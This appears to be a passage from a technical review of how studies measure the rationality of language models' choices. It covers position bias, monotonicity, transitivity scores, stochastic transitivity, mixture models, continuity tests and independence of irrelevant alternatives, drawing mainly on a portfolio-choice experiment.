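Buchanan and Foster argue that a low label-invariance score has "no economic consequence" because models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, and the user then gets the same portfolio whichever label the model picks. They are right that the choice of label doesn't matter when the portfolios are identical, but their own results on pairs of different portfolios conflict with the claim that position bias appears only in that case.

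A model favours the same position in both orders when its position bonus is larger than the logit difference from the portfolios' content. When the portfolios are identical, that difference is zero, so even a tiny bonus determines the choice.

But position also decided 14% of trade-offs (a higher return with a higher risk) and 42% of near-ties (about the same estimated utility). The average difference in content was 4.2 logits on trade-offs and 1.8 on near-ties, compared with 6.1 when one portfolio was better on both attributes. The rates for each open-weight model come from 180 pairs of each type:

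| Model | Label-invariance index | Trade-offs decided by position | Near-ties decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 14% | 38% |

The label-invariance index is a poor predictor of the other two columns. Gemma 4 has the worst score but is the least affected by position in trade-offs, while Llama 3.1 8B has the best score and is affected more than three times as often. One reason is that a difference in return or risk moves Gemma's logits far more than Llama's, so a larger bonus is needed to outweigh that difference in Gemma.

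When position decides a choice, one of the two orders produces the portfolio that the model values less. If a user asks once, with the portfolios in a random order, the model would therefore lean towards the lower-valued portfolio in about 7% of trade-offs and 21% of near-ties. The order may not be random, because a fund company that knows which position a model favours could list its own product there.

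The best defence of Buchanan and Foster's view is that the choice between nearly tied options matters little by the model's own standards, though the user may still care about the difference.

Mazeika and colleagues defend position bias differently, arguing that models have learned to use it to express indifference when the prompt forces them to choose. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. They also found that averaging answers over the two orders made a fitted utility model much better at predicting a language model's other choices.

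Neither result shows that the model is indifferent at $3,000. A small preference for the car and a larger bias towards "A" would produce the same six answers. Averaging the orders removes the bias whether it reflects indifference or an ordinary defect, so it would improve predictions in either case. Testing more sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would help. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" in both orders from $2,000 to $8,000, indifference would be an implausible explanation for so wide a range.

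Some of Buchanan and Foster's numbers do support the idea for exact ties. Qwen 3 14B has an average gap of at least 7.6 logits between identical portfolios, but its average position bonus is only 1.4 logits on the trade-offs used to estimate its preferences. A constant bonus would be the same in both cases. Perhaps the model detects that the two descriptions are identical and gives a default answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that models grading pairs of answers, with the option of a tie, always declared one when the answers were identical, which is consistent with this explanation. A low label-invariance score may therefore be partly due to forcing the model to choose.

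Position also matters outside finance. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), models judged pairs of texts in several languages. They chose whichever text came first in both orders 15.0% of the time and whichever came second in both orders 4.2% of the time, so position decided about 19% of comparisons. The bias was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and texts written by models. The share of choices decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. These rates are not directly comparable with the portfolio results, because they depend on how close the options are, but they are strong evidence that position matters even when the options differ.

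### Monotonicity

Buchanan and Foster test monotonicity on pairs in which one portfolio has both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. If i is that portfolio and j is the other, their *monotonicity index* is

M = 1 if P(i) > P(j), and 0 otherwise

They apply this rule after correcting for position, then average over the menus. All twelve models score 1.000, and the seven open-weight models also score 1.000 under both alternative wordings.

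The test is easy because the correct option has both the higher return and the lower risk. A model would pass if it chose by return alone, by risk alone, or by any weighting of the two that favors higher returns and lower risk. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can tell which numbers are larger and whether higher or lower is better for each, but not that it weighs return against risk consistently.

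The index also ignores how strongly the model favours the better portfolio. For example, compare a portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation to one with a 9% return and a 25% standard deviation. To predict how often a model would choose the first, one can use the utility function that Buchanan and Foster fit to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of β is 0.0091, which makes the first portfolio better by about 2.9 units of utility. But one unit corresponds to only 0.039 logits in this model, so the gap is 0.11 logits and the model should choose the better portfolio about 53% of the time. It would get the full monotonicity score on this pair even though it would give users the worse portfolio in almost half of its answers.

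The results are more reassuring when the differences are larger. The average gap on these menus is 6.1 logits, so a typical open-weight model almost never picks the worse portfolio. The yes-or-no index hides both facts, which an average of P(i) would show.

In Buchanan and Foster's utility function, a chooser who enjoys risk has a negative β, and may fail the test without being irrational. Take one portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, and another with a 5% return and a 30% standard deviation. The values of σ² + μ² are 544 and 925, so the first portfolio's advantage is

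(12 − 5) + β(925 − 544) = 7 + 381β

This is positive for any β above about −0.018, so someone who likes risk with a β of −0.01 passes the test, while someone who likes it slightly more, with a β of −0.02, fails. Both maximise a utility function, so their results differ only because their tastes do.

Even a person who dislikes risk can sensibly choose the option with the lower mean and the higher standard deviation. For example, one gamble might pay $1 with probability 80% and $100 with probability 20%, while another pays $10 with probability 99% and $1,000 with probability 1%. The first has a higher mean ($20.80 against $19.90) and a much lower standard deviation (about $40 against $99), but many cautious people would take the second because it never pays less than $10. Buchanan and Foster describe their results as evidence that models respect stochastic dominance, which is a comparison of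 whole distributions of outcomes. But their prompts give only a mean and a standard deviation, which are not enough to establish dominance.

### A harder test of monotonicity

In their main test, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, compare each version of an option with the same rival, rather than with the other versions, and check whether the model chooses better versions at least as often as worse ones. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder might run from a drug that eases a single symptom to a drug that cures the disease. To make sure the order was clear, they kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in exactly the intended order and that passed two further checks.

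Each version then faced 30 fixed rivals, with ten answers in each order. If p₁ to p₇ are the rates at which the seven versions beat a given rival, the model passes when

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The score is the share of the 3,000 combinations of ladder and rival that pass. The results are far from 1.000:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
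| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved the scores of all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Larger models did not always do better, since Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns.

These percentages are lower than the share of individual steps that go the right way, because a single reversal anywhere on the ladder fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps between the seven versions independently had a 90% chance of going the right way, only 53% of sequences would pass. On the same assumption, Nano's 25.3% corresponds to about 80% per step, and Mini's 74.3% to about 95%. However, flat sequences also pass, so a model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the rival passes even though it has not responded to the improvements.

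Still, the contrast with the portfolio results shows that it is much easier to recognise the better of two options on the same menu than to give it the right weight against a third option on separate menus. A comparable test for portfolios would hold one portfolio fixed, raise the return of a second one point at a time, and check that the probability of choosing the second never fell.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret a failure as intransitivity, where the model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, yet prefers B to the improved A. Some failures have this form, but the score also counts milder ones. For example, if the improvement lowers A's win rate against B from 100% to 60%, the sequence fails even though the model still chooses the improved A more often than B, so there is no cycle.

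## Scores for transitivity

A cycle needs at least three comparisons, so every score for transitivity combines answers from at least three prompts. A score of 0.95 can mean different things, depending on which triads the researcher counts and what score random answers would get.

### Counting cycles

The simplest score is the share of triads without a cycle. For each pair in a triad, the researcher notes which option the model chose more often. Three pairs with two possible winners each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Two of these are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A program that flipped a coin for every pair would score 75% on average, so a score of 80% is only five percentage points above chance.

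Kendall's *coefficient of consistence* rescales the count of cycles so that random choices score close to 0. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports it for a judging model called JEV, which compared every pair among 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triads in these comparisons, 639 were cycles, so 99.2% had no cycle. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of 639 to 21,320, the largest number of cycles that 80 options can produce. JEV scores 0.970, while random choices would produce 20,540 cycles on average and score about 0.04.

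The chance level also depends on which answers the prompt allows. Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent", so each pair has three possible results and each triad has 27. Of these, 13 fit a ranking that allows ties, so random answers would pass 48% of the time if the score treats indifference as the axiom does.

Some researchers use larger sets. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, score subsets of K items and find that scores fall as K grows. Some of this fall is simple arithmetic, because the chance that random choices among K options contain no cycle is

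K! / 2^(K(K−1)/2)

The probability that random choices between pairs of options are transitive is 75% for three options, 37.5% for four, 12% for five and 0.24% for seven. Wasson and colleagues compared seven moral principles at a time, so random answers would pass their 50% test in about one set in 400. A pass rate of 36 sets out of 60 is far above chance.

If the model has compared every pair of options and there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so testing larger sets finds no new kind of failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

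Position bias can create cycles or hide them. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking if the prompts list A before B, B before C, and A before C. If the last prompt lists C before A instead, the model will produce a cycle. With mirrored menus, which show each pair in both orders, it would choose each option half the time and so show no preference. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found both strong position bias and poor transitivity in models of that time, and the bias may have caused some of the cycles.

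### The directional-triad index

Buchanan and Foster score a triad of portfolios a, b and c only if the model's choices from the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) leave a cycle possible. If the model prefers a to b and b to c, or c to b and b to a, the two choices form a chain and the triad is *directional*. It scores 1 if the choice between a and c agrees with the chain, and 0 if it completes a cycle. If b beats both other portfolios or loses to both, no choice between a and c can produce a cycle, so the triad gets no score.

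The *transitivity index* is the share of directional triads that are not cycles. For example, one of the models that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned had 5 cycles in 120 directional triads, which gives an index of 0.958.

A model that chose by coin flip would score 50% on this index, compared with 75% on the simple share, because four of the eight possible patterns are directional and two of those four are cycles.

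The index also makes rare cycles look more common than they are. A cycle is directional whichever portfolio has the label b. A triad without a cycle is directional only if b is the middle-ranked portfolio, which happens a third of the time when the labels are random. If a share q of all triads are cycles, the expected index is therefore

1 − q / (q + (1 − q)/3) = 1 − 3q / (1 + 2q)

When q, the share of triads that are cycles, is 1%, the index is about 0.97. Subtracting the index from 1 would therefore overestimate the share of cycles by a factor of three.

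The twelve models in the portfolio experiment scored as follows:

| Transitivity index | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | Llama 3.1 (70B), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini |
| 0.994 | Ministral 3 (8B), Llama 3.1 (8B) |
| 0.987 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| 0.986 | Gemma 2 (9B) |
| 0.983 | Qwen 3 (14B) |
| 0.968 | Gemma 4 (31B) |
| 0.957 | Qwen 3 (8B) |
| 0.857 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |

The labels in this experiment were probably not random. Each open-weight model faced 180 triads, and random labels would make about 60 of them directional. One cycle in 60 directional triads would give a score of 0.983, but Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 (8B) both scored 0.994, so each must have had one cycle in at least 154 directional triads. A high number of directional triads makes sense because Buchanan and Foster built their triads as chains, with b usually between a and c. For these two models, the index is almost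 the same as the share of all triads without a cycle.

Claude 4.5 Haiku is the outlier, with a score of 0.857, or one cycle in every seven directional triads. Buchanan and Foster include this score in their table but overlook it in their discussion, where they give the range as 0.957 to 1.000. If Haiku's triads were directional about as often as Ministral's, it produced more than 20 cycles. If far fewer were directional, the score could be based on only a few cases, since six consistent triads out of seven also give 0.857.

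Sampling error may have caused Haiku's cyclic triads, because its preferences come from only 25 answers per menu. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini went through the same procedure and scored 1.000. Haiku also doesn't seem to choose more randomly than Sonnet in general, since its scale parameter κ is higher (0.393, compared with 0.284). Repeating Haiku's cyclic triads with several hundred answers each would cheaply show whether sampling error caused them.

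Cycles are more common when models judge texts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of human preferences between long answers to questions, also tested models as judges. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The study classes a triad as "not testable" if one answer has already beaten both of the others, which is similar to leaving out triads that are not directional. If the rates exclude those triads, they correspond to indices of 0.953, 0.878 and 0.847. Portfolios differ on only two numbers, and a model that applied any fixed formula to those numbers would never produce a cycle. Long answers differ in accuracy, clarity, tone and many other qualities, so a model has more room to weigh different qualities in different comparisons.

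### How often A must beat C

Counting cycles treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority as the same preference. Weak stochastic transitivity does too. It requires a model to choose A over C at least half the time if it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Other conditions use the sizes of the majorities.

If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, *moderate stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the less frequent of those two wins. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the more frequent one. *Is Complexity the Problem?* explains that the strong condition follows if every choice depends only on the options' positions on a single scale, because A and C must then be at least as far apart as A and B, or B and C.

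If each option has one fixed utility and the model chooses by softmax, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C. For example, if the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C.

The *high-certainty model* requires every pair to follow the same ranking at least 90% of the time. The mixture model of transitive preference allows several rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice. The table gives the lowest rate at which A can beat C under each condition, for two examples:

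| Condition | A beats B 60%, B beats C 80% | A beats B 90%, B beats C 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 40% | 80% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 80% | 90% |
| High-certainty model | Fails at any rate | 90% |
| Fixed utilities with softmax | Exactly 86% | Exactly 98.8% |

Transitivity scores can vary considerably with the condition tested. In *JEV versus LLMs*, JEV satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.37% of 11,841 ordered triples but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.21%. Its preferences were much more consistent in direction than in strength.

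Failing the strong condition need not be irrational. Suppose a traveller is torn between Cardiff and Bangkok and picks each half the time, but always prefers Cardiff with a free breakfast to Cardiff without one. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires her to choose Cardiff with breakfast over Bangkok every time. But a free breakfast is a small benefit, and most people in her position would still be torn. Chawla and colleagues' deficit measures departures from this strong condition, so some of it could come from reasonable choices like hers.

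The high-certainty model is also strict because it requires choices to be decisive as well as transitive. A language model with a perfectly stable ranking fails if it splits its choices 80–20 between two closely matched options.

### The mixture model

The mixture model would suit a chooser whose priorities vary, so that it ranks the options ABC one day and BCA the next. If the chooser draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

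Two-thirds is also the limit for an even cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". The average over a mixture of rankings cannot exceed two either, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Since C beats A whenever A does not beat C, the same condition can be written as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

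This is the *triangle inequality*. It must hold for every triad with the options taken in every order.

Neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture model implies the other, as Wasson and colleagues show with two examples:

- A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, because a half is enough. The mixture model fails, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. (Every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so A would always beat C.)
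- A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 40% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity fails, because the majorities form a cycle. The mixture model holds, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8.

For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test of the mixture model, provided that each pair's two probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. More than five options require further conditions, and it is easier to work with the rankings themselves. Wasson and colleagues' seven principles form 21 pairs and can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Each ranking is written as a list of 21 ones and zeros, one for each pair, and treated as a point in 21-dimensional space. The mixtures of these rankings fill a solid shape, the *linear ordering polytope*, with the 5,040 points as its corners. A computer searches for non-negative weights on the corners that add up to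 1 and reproduce the language model's 21 choice probabilities. A set of probabilities passes if such weights exist. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, compared with the 36 that passed weak stochastic transitivity.

Temperature never changes which option is more likely, so on a fixed set of prompts the test of weak stochastic transitivity gives the same result at every temperature. The result for the high-certainty model depends on temperature, because a 90% majority requires a gap of 2.2 between the two options' logits at temperature 1 but only 1.1 at temperature 0.5.

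Temperature can also change whether the mixture model fits. Suppose the probabilities in the 60–60–40 example come from a language model running at temperature 1. As the temperature falls, the majorities in the cycle grow. Below about 0.58, each majority exceeds two-thirds and the mixture model no longer fits, although the logits are the same. A claim that a language model's choices fit a mixture of rankings should therefore include the temperature.

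Chawla and colleagues try to recover the rankings, which goes further than a pass or fail. In their statistical model, each component of the mixture gives every item a score. For each choice, the language model in effect draws a component. It then either flips a coin, with a probability that the researchers estimate, or favours the item with the higher score, more strongly when the difference is large. They summarise the result as an effective number of components, which is 1 when a single component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

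On the dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number ranges from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and is 2.57 for human answers. Across all four tasks, 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task have an effective number of 1.00, and most of the others need at least two components.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb competing perspectives from the millions of people who wrote their training text. This is plausible for moral dilemmas and jokes, but it doesn't fit the factual tasks very well. OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of components of 4.86 when it compares the populations of American cities, and Qwen 2.5 14B has 4.48 for the half-lives of isotopes. These questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's values. The components may instead reflect different cues, such as how famous a city is and how large its state is. The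 highest numbers are also the least certain, because the method recovered up to four components well in tests on simulated data but did worse with five.

Chawla and colleagues' result is also in tension with Wasson and colleagues', but both can be true, because several rankings may predict a model's choices better than one ranking does without describing them fully. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues can fit lies inside the linear ordering polytope, because each component is equivalent to a random draw of rankings. The 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' test lie outside it, so no mixture of such components could reproduce them exactly.

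### Bayes factors and the Llama experiment

When researchers have only sampled answers, they have to judge whether an apparent violation could be due to chance. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) did this for ten Meta models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3, each in a base version, which continues text, and a chat or instruct version, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

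The models chose between gambles from experiments on people, in five sets of five gambles each. Three sets came from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and two from a 2014 study that Davis-Stober co-wrote. In one of Tversky's sets, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference is obvious between the first and last gambles, so the same person may choose the one with the better odds, which completes a cycle.

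Song and colleagues tested 10 models on five sets of five gambles. Each set makes 20 pairs when order counts. They showed each pair in six formats, with the odds as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". They ran every prompt with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 trials. They combined the two orders of each pair, which gave 20 answers per model for each pair in each format.

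For each combination of model, set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, one for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture model. This makes 600 in total. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(answers | transitive model) / P(answers | unconstrained model)

A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed answers are under a transitive model and under an unconstrained model, which allows any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones. The probability under each model is an average over all the choice probabilities that model allows. A Bayes factor of 5 means the answers were five times as likely under the transitive model. Following a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, Song and colleagues treat a value above 3.16 (the square root of 10) as substantial evidence for transitivity. They treat a value below 0.316 as substantial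 evidence against transitivity and count it as a violation. Values in between are inconclusive.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The prompt format also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and the prize with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues conclude that the models were generally transitive and suggest that fine-tuning may have made the chat and instruct versions more variable.

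The low number of violations is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it appears. A model that always answers "Gamble 1" would split every pair 10–10 once the two orders are combined. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for a condition is the probability that it holds given the answers, divided by the probability that it held before them. For five gambles, Song and colleagues put the probability beforehand at 12% for weak stochastic transitivity and 5% for the mixture model.

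After 10–10 splits, each pair is still equally likely to lean either way, so the share for weak stochastic transitivity stays at 12% and its Bayes factor is exactly 1. But the plausible probabilities now cluster around 50%, where the triangle inequalities hold easily, so the share for the mixture model rises to about 95% and its Bayes factor is about 19. The language model has no preference between any two gambles, yet its choices produce strong evidence for the mixture model and no violations.

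The base models' results fit this pattern, because the mixture model consistently described their choices best. The base models may have passed because they answered by position or nearly at random, while the chat and instruct versions had clearer preferences and so more opportunity to violate the triangle inequalities. Data on how often each model chose the first gamble would help distinguish this explanation from Song and colleagues'.

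The 20 answers per pair were also not fully independent. The researchers reset the random seed before every trial, so the same few random draws determined the answers to every question, and their list of ten seeds contains one number twice. The three researchers later worked with Wasson and colleagues, who avoided both problems by reading choice probabilities directly.

### Evidence that transitivity holds

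A Bayes factor can provide evidence for transitivity as well as against it. Conventional significance tests can only provide evidence against transitivity, because they take it as the null hypothesis. When a model has given few answers, such a test will almost never detect a violation.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the starting assumption. Toyoda's test assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject this. For a pair in which one option won a share p of n answers, the evidence that it really is ahead is

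D = 2n [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

D is 0 for an even split and grows with the margin and the number of answers. Suppose that the majorities in a triad rank A above B and B above C, and also A above C. The true preferences could still form a cycle if the majority for A over C arose by chance, or if the majorities for A over B and B over C both did. The triad's score is therefore the smaller of two numbers: D for A and C, and the sum of D for the other two pairs. If the lowest score among all the triads is above 4.23, the researcher can conclude that weak stochastic transitivity holds, with at most about a 5% risk of error. This threshold is the same for any number of options.

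The threshold assumes large samples, and Toyoda's simulations use between 100 and 900 answers per pair. Buchanan and Foster collected 50 answers per pair from Claude and GPT models, counting both orders. With that sample size, the threshold would require A to beat C at least 33 times in every triad. Closely matched options need far more data: if A wins 55% of its comparisons with C, passing the test takes more than 420 answers for that pair.

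## Scores for continuity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives

All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment score 1.000 for continuity, while their scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) range from 0.122 to 0.920. This is weak evidence that the models satisfy continuity better than IIA, because almost any chooser passes the continuity test, even one that answers at random, and a sensible chooser can score low on IIA.

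### The path test for continuity

Buchanan and Foster start with a portfolio c that the model ranks below a fixed reference b, and gradually turn it into a portfolio a that the model ranks above b. Continuity requires a point of exact indifference along the way. For example, c might have an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a might have 14% and 10%. The portfolios between them are

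γ(t) = (1 − t)c + ta

where t runs from 0 to 1. A quarter of the way along, the portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 25%. At points along this path, the model has to choose between the path portfolio and b. (In Tak and colleagues' version, the probability in a gamble changes instead.)

Let g(t) be the log-odds gap between the path portfolio at t and the reference. It is negative where the model prefers the reference and positive where it prefers the path portfolio. The ideal *continuity index* is

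K = 1 if g(t) = 0 for some t between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise

Checking every t would take infinitely many prompts, so Buchanan and Foster use a finite grid of points between the two ends, with eight points per path for hosted models:

K = 1 if the lowest g on the grid ≤ 0 ≤ the highest g on the grid, and 0 otherwise

If there is no exact tie, a path passes when the model prefers the reference at some grid points and the path portfolio at others. Scores in the main experiment are perfect. The seven open-weight models also score 1.000 under both alternative wordings, except Llama 3.1 (8B), which scores 0.975 with the compact layout.

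### Abrupt changes of preference

No finite set of choices can refute continuity, because a smooth curve can join any finite set of gaps. The grid index checks only for a change of sign, which a sudden jump also produces.

Suppose an investor always chooses the higher return and considers risk only to break ties. If the reference has a return of 9% and a standard deviation of 20%, she rejects every portfolio on the example path up to and including the one with a 9% return, and accepts every portfolio after it. She rejects the 9% portfolio because it is riskier than the reference. Since she is never indifferent, she violates continuity, but she passes the test if the grid has points on both sides of her switch from rejecting to accepting.

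The change of sign is also nearly guaranteed, because the test applies only to paths whose endpoints the model has already ranked in the required order. If the model prefers a to the reference and the reference to c, the gap has opposite signs at the two ends. A path can then fail only if the gap has the same sign at every grid point between them.

One of the Llama models that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned scored 0.933 because two of its paths failed. On both, the log-odds moved steadily in one direction but did not reach zero on the grid. These failures are not evidence of a jump. The log-odds may have crossed zero between the last grid point and the end of the path.

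Random answers would nearly always pass. A program that flipped a coin at each of eight grid points would produce both signs with probability 1 − 2/2⁸, or 99.2%.

A better test would narrow down the point where the preference changes. The researcher could test the portfolio halfway between the two neighbouring grid points on either side of it, then repeat this on whichever half contains the change. If the gaps shrank towards zero, there would be no sign of a jump at that resolution. If they stayed near −5 and +5 when the portfolios differed by a hundredth of a percentage point, a jump would be the much more likely explanation.

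### The IIA index

To test IIA, Buchanan and Foster offer a model portfolios a and b, then add a portfolio c with a lower return and a higher risk than both. Let D be the change in the log-odds of a against b:

D = ln[P(a)/P(b)] without c − ln[P(a)/P(b)] with c

The *IIA index* is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

It equals 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as the shift grows. The last column of this table shows what each shift would do to a pair that the model had split evenly:

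| Shift in log-odds | Change in the odds | IIA index | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.95 | 52–48 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.54 | 73–27 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.24 | 88–12 |

The highest score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B), corresponds to a shift of about 0.16. The lowest, 0.122 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a shift of about 2.7, which changes the odds by a factor of 15.

A model can get a low score and still prefer the same portfolio. If the gap between a and b falls from 6 logits to 4, the index is 0.24, but a's share of the choices between them only drops from 99.8% to 98.2%. If the gap goes from 0.4 to −0.4, the index is higher, at 0.62, although a's share falls from 60% to 40% and the model now prefers b. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable while the strength of their preferences is not. They may be right, but the index cannot establish this,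 and a count of reversals would be more direct evidence.

Sampling error also lowers the scores of the Claude and GPT models. Even if a model satisfies IIA exactly, odds estimated from 50 answers to each menu will differ between menus by chance. The index will then average about 0.84 for pairs that split evenly, and about 0.69 for pairs that split 95–5 if the researcher adds half a count to each option. The four models with sampled answers score between 0.301 and 0.586, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, but it does make comparisons with open-weight models unfair.

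Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) correct for this kind of error in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option but gives slightly different answers to identical requests. They measured every menu twice, used the difference between the repeats to estimate noise's contribution to the squared shift, and subtracted it.

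### Position bias and IIA scores

Buchanan and Foster write that IIA scores "covary strongly" with label-invariance scores, and suggest that sensitivity to position lies behind both. They cite Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (14B), which score badly on both measures. The full set of results is much less tidy:

| Model | Label invariance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 |
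| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Across the twelve models, the correlation between label-invariance and IIA scores is only 0.24, and it drops to −0.11 without Llama 3.1 (8B). The rank correlation across all twelve is 0.42. Gemma 2 has the second-best label-invariance score but one of the worst IIA scores. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores 0.000 for label invariance but does better on IIA than Gemma 2. Gemini and Gemma 4 also score 0.000 for label invariance, yet their IIA scores are 0.802 and 0.122.

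Changing the prompt is a better check because it holds the model fixed. The compact layout greatly improves Ministral 3's label invariance but only raises its IIA score from 0.824 to 0.860. The neutral wording greatly worsens Gemma 2's label invariance but hardly changes its IIA score (0.327 to 0.349). Similarly, one fine-tuned Llama scores 0.997 for label invariance but 0.587 for IIA, and another scores 0.996 and 0.496.

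This independence is unsurprising, since Buchanan and Foster correct the log-odds for position before computing the IIA index. The scale parameter κ may matter more, because the same change in utility shifts the log-odds further in a model with a larger κ.

### Is IIA a requirement of rationality?

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in 1960, and later writers turned it into a story about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the two buses should be equally popular. IIA requires the odds of car against red bus to stay even, so the commuter would have to choose each option a third of the time. That means driving less often merely because a bus of another colour was added. It would be much more sensible to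 keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But this doubles the odds of car against red bus, a shift of 0.69 in log odds, and gives the commuter an IIA index of 0.67.

A commuter who violates IIA can still be maximising utility. In a random utility model, IIA follows from the assumption that each option gets an independent Gumbel shock. If the two buses share a shock (a rainy morning makes both less attractive), the model predicts that adding the second bus draws riders mostly from the first. A violation of IIA is therefore evidence against the logit model with fixed utilities, not against utility maximisation in general.

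All random utility models satisfy a weaker condition called *regularity*. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) defines it to mean that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. The commuter's choices satisfy regularity because adding the blue bus doesn't make the car or the red bus more likely to be chosen.

The bus story is a weaker defence of the models in the portfolio experiment, where the new portfolio is worse than both of the others and there is little reason to choose it. Suppose the model chooses c with probability ε, and p is the probability of the less popular of a and b before c arrives. Under regularity neither a nor b can gain, so c can take at most ε from either one, and the largest possible shift is

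−ln(1 − ε/p)

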